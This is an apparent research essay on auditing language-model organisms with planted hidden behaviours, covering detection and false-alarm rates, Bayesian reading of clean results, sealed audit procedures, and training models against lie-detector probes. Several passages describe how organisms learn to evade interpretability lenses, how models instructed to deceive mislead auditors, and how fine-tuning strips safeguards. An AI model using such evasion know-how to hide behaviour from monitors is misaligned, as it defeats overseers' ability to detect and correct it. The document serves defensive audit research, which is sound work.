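Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are easier to read partly because their training examples have an unnatural style. A student model is trained only on its teacher's ordinary replies, so it may learn the behaviour without the style. They have not tested this explanation, but if it is right, a tool that does well on directly trained organisms may be detecting how researchers wrote the training data.

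These models are small and their habits are harmless, so the two averages are weak evidence of how often an oracle would expose deception in a large commercial model. But they do show that a detection rate can fall by more than half when the training method changes, even if the planted behaviour and its frequency stay roughly the same. A benchmark that uses only one training method cannot reveal such a drop.

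### Do better organisms give better audits?

Some of the variation might come from training damage. Wang and colleagues re-audited 19 OLMo organisms from the same suite and found that the logit lens worked better on those that remained closer to their base model. Its performance correlated with the organisms' general knowledge (0.76), chat quality (0.61) and naturalness of reasoning text (0.58). A plausible reason is that the lens relies on the model's normal way of turning activations into words, which heavy training may disrupt.

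The audits of their own 163 clinical organisms gave less consistent results. An AI auditor investigated each organism three times. It was most successful with the race bias, followed by the gender bias and then the age bias. Without tools, the auditor did better on organisms that mentioned the patient's race, gender or age in their written reasoning (correlation 0.79). A team that had planted only the race bias would have reported much better audit results than one that had planted only the age bias, even with the same base model and auditor.

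The correlations with the organisms' condition had opposite signs for the two biases. Among organisms with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy produced a larger number of relevant words under the Jacobian lens (a correlation of 0.49) and mentioned race more often in their reasoning (0.34). On one question, the lens showed the patient's race in two organisms, but showed "minimal" and "minimizing" only in the more accurate one. Among organisms with the gender bias, better chat quality correlated with fewer relevant words under the lens (−0.40).

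The result for the gender bias is hard to reconcile with the idea that less damage always makes a planted behaviour easier to read. Wang and colleagues describe all these relationships as correlational and do not claim that an organism's condition affects the audit.

An alternative explanation is that the training settings affect both how much medical knowledge a model keeps and how well the lens can read its bias. A gentle training run might preserve the knowledge and also teach a readable bias, without the knowledge making the bias more readable. The organisms are also not all independent, because many are the same trained adapter at different strengths. One unusual training run can therefore produce several similar points on a graph.

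Selecting the organisms could also have created a correlation between damage and bias strength, because the team audited only those that passed its limits for the planted bias. If badly damaged organisms passed only when their bias was especially strong, damage and strength would be correlated among the audited organisms even if they were unrelated among all the candidates.

A causal test would change the organism's condition without changing the planted bias. Researchers could, for example, use unrelated training to reduce an organism's chat quality, confirm that it still expressed the bias at the same rate, and repeat the audit. They would also need to apply equally heavy training that does not reduce chat quality, since any further training might disturb the bias.

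### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a team tests its audit on ten organisms and finds the planted behaviour in all ten. Its true miss rate, m, is the share of organisms of this kind in which the audit would fail. If the ten results are independent, the probability of ten successes is (1 − m)^10. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − m)^10 = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

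An audit with a perfect score on ten organisms could therefore still miss about a quarter of similar organisms. With 20 successes out of 20, the upper bound on the miss rate falls to 14%, and the team would need 59 successes in a row to bring it below 5%.

Organisms that share a behaviour or a training method provide less information than this calculation assumes. A perfect score on AuditBench's 56 organisms would give a bound of about 5% if the tests were independent. But if an audit always succeeded or failed on all four versions of a behaviour together, there would be only 14 independent tests, one per behaviour, and the bound would be about 19%.

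The bound also applies only to models like those tested. If all ten organisms learned their behaviours from example conversations, their results place no limit on how often the audit would miss a behaviour that came from distillation. No formula can correct for this, so the team has to test other kinds of organism or argue that the new model resembles those tested.

To work out how likely a model is to have a hidden behaviour, the auditor also needs the prior, which is the probability before the audit, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of models without a hidden behaviour that the audit flags. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, so the prior is 20%, and the audit flags 5% of the other 800.

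The two oracle averages can serve as illustrative detection rates, although they are shares of judges' verdicts on the investigator's guesses, and the investigator started by assuming that fine-tuning had changed something. With a detection rate of 41.1%, the audit would find about 82 of the 200 models with a hidden behaviour and miss 118. It would also clear 760 of the 800 others, so 118 of the 878 cleared models, or 13%, would have a hidden behaviour. With a detection rate of 16.3%, the audit would miss 167, and 18% of the cleared models would have a hidden behaviour.

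The general formula, with prior π, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, is

P(hidden behaviour | clean result) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

The next table uses the same prior and false-alarm rate throughout.

| Detection rate | Probability after a clean result | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 16.3% (students) | 18% | 45% |
| 41.1% (directly trained organisms) | 13% | 67% |
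| 74% (the worst case after ten successes out of ten) | 6% | 79% |
| 95% | 1% | 83% |

An alarm from the weakest audit more than doubles the probability, while a clean result barely changes it. A tool with a low detection rate can therefore still be worth using, but a developer would be mistaken to treat a clean result from it as a reason to release the model.

How much an auditor gains by running a weak tool several times depends on why the tool misses things. An average detection rate of 41.1% could mean that every run has a 41.1% chance of success on any organism, in which case three clean runs would lower the 20% prior to about 6%. It could also mean that the tool always succeeds on 41.1% of organisms and never on the rest. If its false alarms were equally repeatable, the probability would then be 13% after three clean runs, the same as after one. Teams should therefore report how results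 vary between organisms as well as between repeated runs on the same one. Using a different kind of tool may help more than repeating the same audit, if the two tools do not miss the same behaviours.

### False alarms and harmless oddities

The 5% false-alarm rate in that example was an assumption, and its value matters much more for interpreting an alarm than a clean result. With a 20% prior and a detection rate of 41.1%, increasing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 20% raises the probability after a clean result only from 13% to 16%, but lowers the probability after an alarm from 91% to 34%.

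Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer can use this service to remove a model's safeguards. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) studied how to detect this in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. False alarms matter here because an audit that flagged every unusual model would catch these customers but also block many legitimate ones.

Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of 13 models, eight with known attacks and five with harmless fine-tuning. In one attack, the model learned to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. It could read the customer's training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run code, and test both versions on a set of harmful requests, but it had no access to activations or weights. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10, and the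 team counted a score at or above a chosen threshold as an alarm.

With every tool available and a threshold of 9, the agent raised an alarm in 56.2% of the 160 audits of attacked models and 1% of the 100 audits of harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious and these rates held, the agent would flag about 56 malicious jobs and 99 harmless ones. Only 36% of its alarms would be correct, despite the low false-alarm rate.

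The false-alarm rate is uncertain because 1% of 100 audits is only one false alarm. Even if all the audits were independent, the true rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence, and the audits covered only five models. The detection rate also depended heavily on allowing that one false alarm. It fell to 6.2% when the team allowed none, and rose only to 60.1% when they allowed a 5% false-alarm rate.

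Repeated audits helped here. In one experiment, a second agent read the reports of ten audits and could investigate further before giving a final score. Using only the training data and conversations with the models, it detected 49.4% of attacks without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. The auditor's mistakes evidently varied enough between runs for the second agent to correct many of them.

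Some harmless models received high scores for good reasons. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very usefully. Fine-tuning on innocent data can weaken safeguards by accident, so the auditor may have correctly noticed a problem the customer never intended. The label "harmless" referred to the customer's purpose, so a model with that label could still be unsafe.

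White-box tools produce false alarms. When Szablewski and colleagues gave Gemma prompts about food and military matters, autoencoder features related to Italian food and submarines exceeded the team's noise threshold even in the original model. An auditor who examined only an organism might have taken the same features as evidence of training. Behaviour can mislead in the same way. OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its replies on military subjects before any fine-tuning, so a few such replies would not show that anyone had trained it to mention them.

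The team estimated the noise in its oracle results by applying the judge for one planted behaviour to organisms with a different one. If guesses about an Italian-food organism often satisfied the submarine judge, a match on a submarine organism would be weak evidence that the oracle had found the behaviour. At the earlier layer, the upper bounds on the rate of false matches ranged from 2.7% to 6.4%, and almost all the false matches came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. There were no false matches at the later layer. This check measures how often the judge accepts a wrong answer, but not how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

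Measuring that requires control models. A benchmark can include the base model, a model with similar training but only ordinary behaviour, and a model with a harmless distractor behaviour. The third control tests whether the auditor can tell a dangerous change from one that is only odd.

A distractor control for the hypothetical model B, for instance, could respond to the sentence about unfiltered replies by leaving out greetings instead of safety warnings. Both models would probably have a direction that becomes active when they read "unfiltered", and both would differ from the base model on prompts with that sentence. An auditor who flagged any strong reaction to signs of missing oversight would flag both. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to find out how each model's behaviour changes.

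A benchmark with distractors also needs a rule for what counts as an error. An auditor who reported that the control leaves out greetings would be correct, but calling the model dangerous for that reason would be a false alarm. Scoring the description separately from the judgement of danger avoids penalising an auditor for noticing a real behaviour.

A few controls are not enough to show that an audit's false-alarm rate is low. The formula for the miss rate applies here too, so an audit that raises no alarms on five controls could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 45%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 independent controls without an alarm.

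### Behaviours nobody planted

Researchers build model organisms to learn about models whose faults arose some other way. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, tested three white-box tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The main difficulty was establishing the correct answers, because no one had decided in advance why the models behaved as they did.

The study got its results by experimenting with prompts. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in real and simulated conversations, then edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the calculation unchanged, the error appeared in one of 30. The misleading names had apparently caused the mistake.

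Each experiment measured how much an edit to a conversation changed the frequency of a behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and the proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour substantially. A change of at least 50 percentage points counted as substantial, and a change of at most 15 points counted as not substantial. In some conditions, Claude could also make up to five calls to a white-box tool. Depending on the tool, Claude could question an activation oracle, read the features from a sparse autoencoder, or use a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences.

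None of the tools improved Claude's predictions overall about either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. The researchers also had an AI agent spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools improved some predictions but made others worse.

The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly said that the feature caused the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. For example, a tool might report that Gemma was representing the input names and a range of numbers, but the predictor would still have to guess whether the names had caused the mistake.

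Planted behaviours are often easier to find because they can make a readout contain something unrelated to the conversation. If "submarine" appears in a readout while the model discusses the weather, the auditor has an obvious lead. The natural behaviours in this study depended on something already in the conversation, so a readout that mentioned it did not stand out.

This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment differed from audits of model organisms in more than the origin of the behaviours. The predictor already knew what the model had done and had to judge a proposed cause, whereas an auditor of an organism usually has to discover the behaviour. The tools also used one model's activations without subtracting a base model's. Testing the same tools on planted behaviours with the same kind of question would show how much of the failure came from the behaviours being natural.

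The study also covered only behaviours that a clear edit to the prompt could explain. Access to internals may matter more when no such edit exists, for instance when a model suspects it is being tested but never says so. The researchers could not allow steering or other interventions, because these would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Their negative result therefore applies only to reading activations, not to what an auditor could learn by changing them.

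Four published cases do not show that these tools suggest explanations an auditor would otherwise miss, which is one defence of using them even if they cannot confirm those explanations. In each case, the natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because some of its training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The researchers found that Claude could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. Ordinary reasoning might therefore have been enough, though the tool may still have saved time.

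Kane and colleagues got more encouraging results on unplanted behaviours with limited-parameter fine-tuning. The two studies are compatible, because a tool could be good at testing a suspected behaviour but poor at explaining why a particular reply went wrong.

A model that tries to mislead its auditor could lower a detection rate more than any change in training method. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, models instructed to deceive led both black-box and white-box audits to confident but wrong answers. Cryptographic theory also shows that some planted behaviours can be practically undetectable even to an auditor with full access to the model.

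## Why the final audit must stay unseen during construction

Detection and false-alarm rates are of little use to a developer if the people who built the organisms already knew how the audit would turn out. Blinding doesn't prevent this, because it hides the planted behaviour from the auditor but doesn't stop the builders from seeing the audit. The audit also has to be sealed, which means hiding its tools, settings and results from the builders until they have finished the organism.

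Suppose the builders of the hypothetical model B, which drops its safety warnings when nobody reviews its replies, have a copy of the auditor's lens. They run it every evening, and whenever it produces "unreviewed" or "skip", they change the training data and start again. After two weeks, it produces nothing of interest, and they give the model to an auditor who knows nothing about it. This blind audit will probably fail, but the failure shows only that the builders kept changing the training data until the lens stopped working.

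An audit can also be hidden from the builders without being blind. If the builders told the auditor what they had planted, the auditor might recognise the behaviour in a readout that would mean nothing to someone who hadn't been told.

Szablewski and colleagues had a language model interpret the output of their activation oracles and steering without telling it the planted behaviour, so those audits were blind. They were not sealed, because the team compared scores across layers and reported the highest for each organism.

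Failed blinding nearly always makes an audit look better than it is. If sealing fails and the builders see the audit during construction, it can look better or worse than it is, depending on how they use what they saw.

### Choosing organisms by their audit results

Training is unreliable, so builders usually make more organisms than they need. If they see the audit results before deciding which to keep, the reported success rate will partly reflect luck.

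Suppose a team trains 20 organisms independently and audits each one ten times. Every audit has a 50% chance of success. The team reports the organism with the highest score.

Any one organism has a 94.5% chance of scoring 7 or lower, but the chance that all 20 do so is only 0.945^20, or about 32%. At least one therefore scores 8 or more in about 68% of cases. If F(k) is the probability that one organism scores k or lower, the average best score is

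E[best] = Σ (1 − F(k)^20) ≈ 7.9, with k running from 0 to 9.

Ten fresh audits of the winning organism would average 5 out of 10, because the organism is not unusual. A team that wanted a difficult benchmark might instead keep the organism with the lowest score, and would then report an average of 2.1 for the same audit.

Fresh audits of the best-scoring organism remove the luck from its score, but not the effect of choosing that organism for its score. Suppose the audit succeeds 70% of the time on ten of the organisms and 30% of the time on the other ten. The best score now averages 9.0 out of 10, and fresh audits of the organism that earned it average about 7, since it nearly always comes from the easier group. The average over all 20 organisms is still 5, which is the figure a developer needs if a new model could resemble any of them.

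Researchers can unintentionally favour organisms on which the audit succeeds. When an audit fails on an organism, a researcher may suspect that the training went wrong, look for a flaw, find one and discard the organism. Organisms on which the audit succeeded don't get the same scrutiny, although some of them probably have the same flaws.

Selection can also affect the black-box side of a comparison. Szablewski and colleagues excluded submarine organisms whose behaviour a language model could guess from ordinary output, which was sensible in a comparison of white-box tools. But the exclusion partly explains the language model's low scores on the remaining organisms, so those scores would be poor evidence that white-box tools find more than a reader of the output does.

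### Training against the audit

Builders can also make the audit part of the training, for example by adding a penalty whenever a lens produces a word related to the planted behaviour. The organism may then learn to keep such words out of the lens's output while behaving as before. A final audit with that lens would underestimate how well the lens works on models not trained to evade it. It would overestimate this if the builders had instead adjusted the training until the lens produced a clear result, perhaps because they wanted a good demonstration.

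AuditBench deliberately trained its organisms not to confess, so direct questioning does worse on them than it would have done before that training. It did not train them against any white-box tool, so comparing such a tool with direct questioning favours the tool. The comparison is still informative about models that conceal things from a questioner but not from someone reading their activations.

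### Tuning the audit on the organisms it reports

Even if the builders never change an organism in response to the audit, the auditors can still tune the audit to the organism by trying several layers, prompts, thresholds or judges and reporting the combination that worked. This almost always makes the audit look better.

Suppose a tool gives a suspicion score to five organisms and five controls, and the scores are pure noise. A threshold fixed in advance would classify half of the ten models correctly on average. If the team chose the threshold after seeing the scores, it would classify an average of 65% correctly.

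Judging standards can shift in the same way. A team that reads the auditor's near misses may decide that "it leaves out safety warnings" is close enough for model B after all. That may be reasonable, but the team would have been less likely to revisit its grading if the audit had already succeeded.

Tuning does much less harm when it doesn't use the right answer. Szablewski and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each organism, choosing the highest value that still produced coherent text. Coherence doesn't depend on whether the text mentions submarines, so this choice could not directly favour a correct guess.

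Other tuning is harmless if it uses separate organisms. Wang and colleagues chose an inexpensive model as their auditor after comparing several candidates with GPT-5 on a small sample of organisms. In a sealed audit, the sampled organisms would count as development organisms and stay out of the final results.

### Selecting with a detector and training against it

An alignment researcher argued in 2025 that selecting models with a detector is very different from training against it. A hypothetical developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that does what its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail.

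If the developer trains 100 AIs from the list, about 10 will be aligned, and 9 of those will pass. Of the 90 misaligned AIs, 9 will also pass. A pass therefore raises the probability that an AI is aligned from 10% to 50%. If the developer keeps training AIs from randomly chosen ideas until one passes, that AI will be aligned half the time.

The developer could instead penalise an AI during training whenever it fails the test. The argument assumes that the test is easy to evade, so that a small change to the weights of any misaligned AI that fails would make it pass and leave it just as misaligned. Training can then remove the penalty by making that change. If all 90 misaligned AIs learn to pass along with the 10 aligned ones, the probability that a passing AI is aligned is back at 10%. This prediction is unproven, since nobody knows exactly which path training would take.

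The same difference appears in everyday tests. If you need a French speaker and ask strangers to translate a sentence, the first to succeed will probably speak French. You can be less sure of this if you put the sentence on a poster around the corner and offer a reward, because that person may have looked up the translation.

Real development lies somewhere between the two. Developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, and they usually push a score as high as they can instead of stopping once they pass. Doing this can overfit to a validation test, although in ordinary machine learning that is usually a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

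The calculation also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. One reader objected that they probably don't, because if alignment is easy many ideas will work, and if it is hard almost none will. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying until something passes will always get a pass eventually, but the result will be aligned only 10% of the time. The chance of alignment depends on how many attempts failed first. It is 50% if the first attempt passes, 10% if the second is the first to pass, and about 1% if the third is. A developer who reported only the final pass would hide the number of failures, which is the most important evidence.

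Another objection is that aligned AIs may be much rarer, and detectors much worse, than the example supposes. If 1% of AIs are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a pass raises the probability that an AI is aligned to about 2%. The argument's author accepts this. He was arguing against the view that a developer who detects misalignment can only halt development or train against the detector. The developer can also discard the model and try another idea, but this does little good when success is that rare.

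Training with a detector does not always lead to wholesale evasion. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI trained chatbots using a probe that checks a middle layer for signs of lying. When labelling the training data, they sent responses that the probe flagged to a reliable but expensive labeller and the rest to a cheap labeller that a plausible lie could fool. They used the labels to train a reward model, which they then used to train the chatbot.

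With the probe set to catch 99% of the lies in the fine-tuning data, undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. This trend is the opposite of what we would expect if larger models were better at exploiting the probe's blind spots. To guard against evasion, the method uses the probe only to influence the labels, so the chatbot never trains directly against the probe's score, and it adds a penalty that discourages large changes in how the chatbot responds. A cheaper version that rejected every flagged response did about as well.

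These results don't justify using the same probe as a final audit. Even in the largest model, it missed at least 14% of the lies, compared with 1% in the data used to calibrate it. The gap may come partly from evasion and partly from differences between the chatbot's own replies and the prewritten examples. A developer relying on the probe alone would not have seen those lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues could count them because the conversations in their dataset always show which answers are false. For the same reason, a monitor reading the text would have done better than the probe.

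### A readout that has already served as a check

Using a detector to select models preserves more of its value than training against it does, but the detector can still no longer serve as a final audit. In the example, every AI the developer keeps has already passed the detector, so running it again would provide no new evidence, even though half of those AIs are misaligned.

The same thing can happen when builders check an organism for damage. One of Wang and colleagues' checks, activation naturalness, uses Patchscopes to score how little an organism's activation differences reveal about the planted behaviour. This is effectively a white-box audit, so builders who use the score to accept, reject or improve organisms have run that audit during construction.

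Suppose builders train 30 organisms and Patchscopes produces relevant words for 12 of them. The builders reject those 12 as unrealistic and release the other 18. Someone then audits the released organisms with Patchscopes and finds nothing. The published detection rate would be 0%, although the tool had worked on 40% of the organisms the builders trained.

Wang and colleagues did not make this mistake. They base their training advice on a combined score that includes activation naturalness, but they audited the organisms with other tools: the Jacobian lens, autoencoder features and honesty steering. Activation naturalness also had little influence on these organisms, since every training method without added chat data scored at least 0.989 out of 1 on it. But the merged organisms, whose adapters they had scaled down, had the highest combined score for each of the three clinical biases, so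 another team that now ran Patchscopes on them and found nothing would be repeating a measurement that had contributed to that score.

Builders can avoid the problem by measuring activation naturalness on every organism and publishing the scores without acting on them. If they do act on the scores, they need a different tool for the final audit. The same applies to checks on text. A judge that learns to recognise an organism from its written reasoning is performing a small black-box audit, so builders who train the organism until the judge fails should not count that failure as evidence that the behaviour is hard to detect.

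### Reporting the best layer

Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles at two layers, and steering and both lenses at three, then reported each organism's highest score. This is a mild form of tuning because there were few options, the rule was the same for every organism, and the team states that the confidence intervals for its oracle scores do not account for the choice of layer.

Luck probably added little to the oracle scores. Each layer's score is based on 120 guesses. If both layers had a true success rate of 50% and the guesses were independent, picking the better layer would add about 2.6 percentage points on average. The real figure may be somewhat higher because the guesses all use the same 20 prompts.

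A larger problem is that the layers really do differ, and an auditor would not know which one to read. The logit-lens scores given earlier for the OLMo submarine organisms came from the last layer. The table compares them with the scores from the second-to-last layer.

| Training method | Next-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| DPO with unrelated data | 7.3% | 9.5% |
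| DPO alone | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Conversations with unrelated data | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Conversations alone | 0.3% | 68.7% |

The organism trained only on conversations is by far the easiest to read at the last layer, but the hardest at the layer before it. At the middle layer, every organism in the table scored below 0.05%. Two teams that had chosen different layers in advance could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about which training method hides a behaviour best.

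A layer that works well for one behaviour may not work well for another. Steering worked considerably better at the middle layer for the Italian-food organisms and at later layers for the submarine organisms. The score at the best layer shows what a tool could achieve if the auditor already knew which layer to use. To estimate what the tool would achieve in practice, a team should choose the layer using organisms with other planted behaviours, report the score at that layer, and list the scores at other layers separately.

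### A procedure for sealing an audit

A team can prevent all of these errors, or at least make them visible, by working in a fixed order:

1. Divide the tools, prompts and organisms into a development set and a final set, and give the final set to someone who takes no part in construction. Closely related organisms belong in the same set. If two organisms are the same adapter at different strengths, for example, auditing one reveals a lot about how the audit will do on the other.
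2. Write down the criteria. These include the expression rate an organism must reach, the layer, the threshold, the number of runs and guesses, and what the judge will accept as a correct answer.
3. Check that each organism shows its planted behaviour and is otherwise intact, using only behavioural tests and development tools.
4. Freeze the weights of the organisms that pass, along with those of the controls. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in a file changes, lets others confirm later that nobody altered them.
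5. Run the final audit once. This can include many runs on each organism, since identical audits often give different results, but the team must have fixed their number in advance.
6. Report every outcome, including the organisms that failed the behavioural tests, the false alarms on controls, the audits that found nothing and any departure from the plan.

The builders can still guess some of the tools in the final audit, since most audit methods are public. But they won't know the exact settings, and they cannot select or retrain organisms using results they have never seen.

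Kane and colleagues followed part of this procedure by preregistering their criteria for choosing AuditBench organisms. But they found the most revealing fraction of trainable parameters by trying seven fractions on the chosen organisms. This is a reasonable way to explore a new method, though it makes the experiment a development audit.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a fuller example in *MECHAUDIT-40*, which addresses a different problem, detecting attacks on a language model while it runs. They divide their data into three stages that share no examples. They use the first to decide how to represent the model's activations and the second to train the detector and set its thresholds. The third contains untouched tasks, which they divided into test groups before scoring anything.

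Their protocol also freezes the model versions, the judge's prompts and the statistical plan before the reported analyses. Nobody may revise these in response to the final results. If a correction is unavoidable, the team must record it as an amendment and discard the final runs it affects. For any second round of training against attacks designed to evade the detector, the team must use new data and label the round as development.

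Guo and colleagues also checked 310 splits for examples that appeared on both sides and found none. Such checks are worthwhile because duplicates are easy to miss. Szablewski and colleagues discovered only after their experiments that about 36% of one dataset they had mixed into their training was duplicated. The main effect there was probably that the organisms saw some examples more than once, but duplicates could also put nearly the same prompt in both a development set and a final set.

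### Cost, debugging and reuse

Sealing an audit takes a lot of work because the team has to build organisms it cannot learn from until the end, and someone outside the team has to keep them. Two research groups could share this work by auditing each other's organisms. Distillation can also produce difficult organisms with fairly little effort. A group that can do neither can still publish its results, as long as it calls the audit a development audit and doesn't present the success rate as an estimate for new models.

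Researchers may also worry about losing the chance to debug. An audit can fail for a trivial reason, such as a wrongly formatted prompt, and such a failure is not evidence that the planted behaviour was well hidden. A full rehearsal on development organisms should catch most of these faults. Researchers can also specify in advance which faults make a run invalid. These should be identifiable without knowing whether the audit found the behaviour, such as empty replies or a crashed tool. If the team corrects the audit after seeing the answers for some organisms, those become development organisms and the corrected audit needs new ones.

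Fixing a threshold in advance can cause failures too. When Hollinsworth and colleagues took probes trained on other datasets and set them to catch 90% of lies, the probes flagged 3.7–14% of honest responses from a Llama model. A probe trained on matching data flagged 0.3%. For a Qwen model, the figures were 43–67% and 1.9%. A sealed audit whose threshold transfers poorly might therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful. The team could recalibrate the threshold on ordinary models or on a separate set of controls, but not on the final organisms. Any false alarms that remain are a real finding, because a developer auditing a new model would face the same difficulty.

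Another objection is that a sealed set of organisms seems wasteful if a team can use it only once. Statisticians have studied a similar problem with holdout data. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes that scientists form hypotheses on an exploration set and confirm them on a holdout before publication. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets researchers consult the same holdout repeatedly.

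Thresholdout compares a result on the training data with the corresponding result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout result with random noise added and subtracts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

This works well only with a large holdout. The algorithm's privacy guarantee limits how far any single item in the holdout can affect the answers. Changing one item can multiply the probability of any set of answers by at most e^ε, where

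ε = 2B / (σn).

B is the budget, σ the noise rate and n the number of items. With a budget of 5, a noise rate of 0.1 and 10,000 items, ε is 0.01, so changing one item alters the probabilities by about 1% at most. With 20 organisms instead of 10,000 items, ε is 5 and the probabilities could change by a factor of up to 148. The guarantee would then be almost useless, and adding enough noise to restore it would obscure the audit's results.

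A team with a few dozen organisms would do better to divide them into batches and test each major version of its audit on an unseen batch, though smaller batches give less precise estimates. It can still use the old batches for development, including to check that a new version still succeeds where the previous one did.

### Sealed tools that resemble the opened ones

Keeping an audit tool from the builders achieves little if they have already used a similar one. For example, the Jacobian lens and the logit lens give identical results at a model's last layer, so builders who used the logit lens there to select organisms would also have selected them by the Jacobian lens, without ever running it. The four tools that Szablewski and colleagues compared all get their main results from differences between an organism's activations and a reference model's. Builders who trained an organism to reduce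 those differences might weaken all four at once.

The value of a second tool depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. In the example with 10% aligned AIs, passing one test raises the probability of alignment to 50%. Passing a second, equally accurate test raises it to 90% if the two tests' errors are independent, but leaves it at 50% if the second test always gives the same result as the first. Independent tests can add up even when each is weak. If 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned AIs are twice as likely as others to pass each of five such tests, passing all five raises the probability of alignment to 24%.

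Researchers rarely know how independent their detection tools are of one another. An experiment proposed in an online discussion would help measure this independence. Researchers would train the AuditBench organisms against one of several detection methods that work on them. They would then measure how much less often the organisms showed the planted behaviour, and how much worse the other methods became at detecting it when it still occurred. If training against the logit lens hardly affected an automated interrogator, the interrogator could serve as the final audit for organisms developed with the lens. If the interrogator's detection rate also fell, a different final audit would be needed, even though the builders had never used the interrogator.

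Until there are such measurements, the safest choice is a final tool that relies on different evidence from the development tools. A team that developed its organisms using activation differences could reserve a test based on fine-tuning or a large prompt search for the final audit. Neither is certain to be independent of the development tools, because a change that removes a behaviour's traces from the activations might also make the behaviour harder to bring out with prompts. The team should name the tools its builders used, so readers can judge how much the final audit resembles them.
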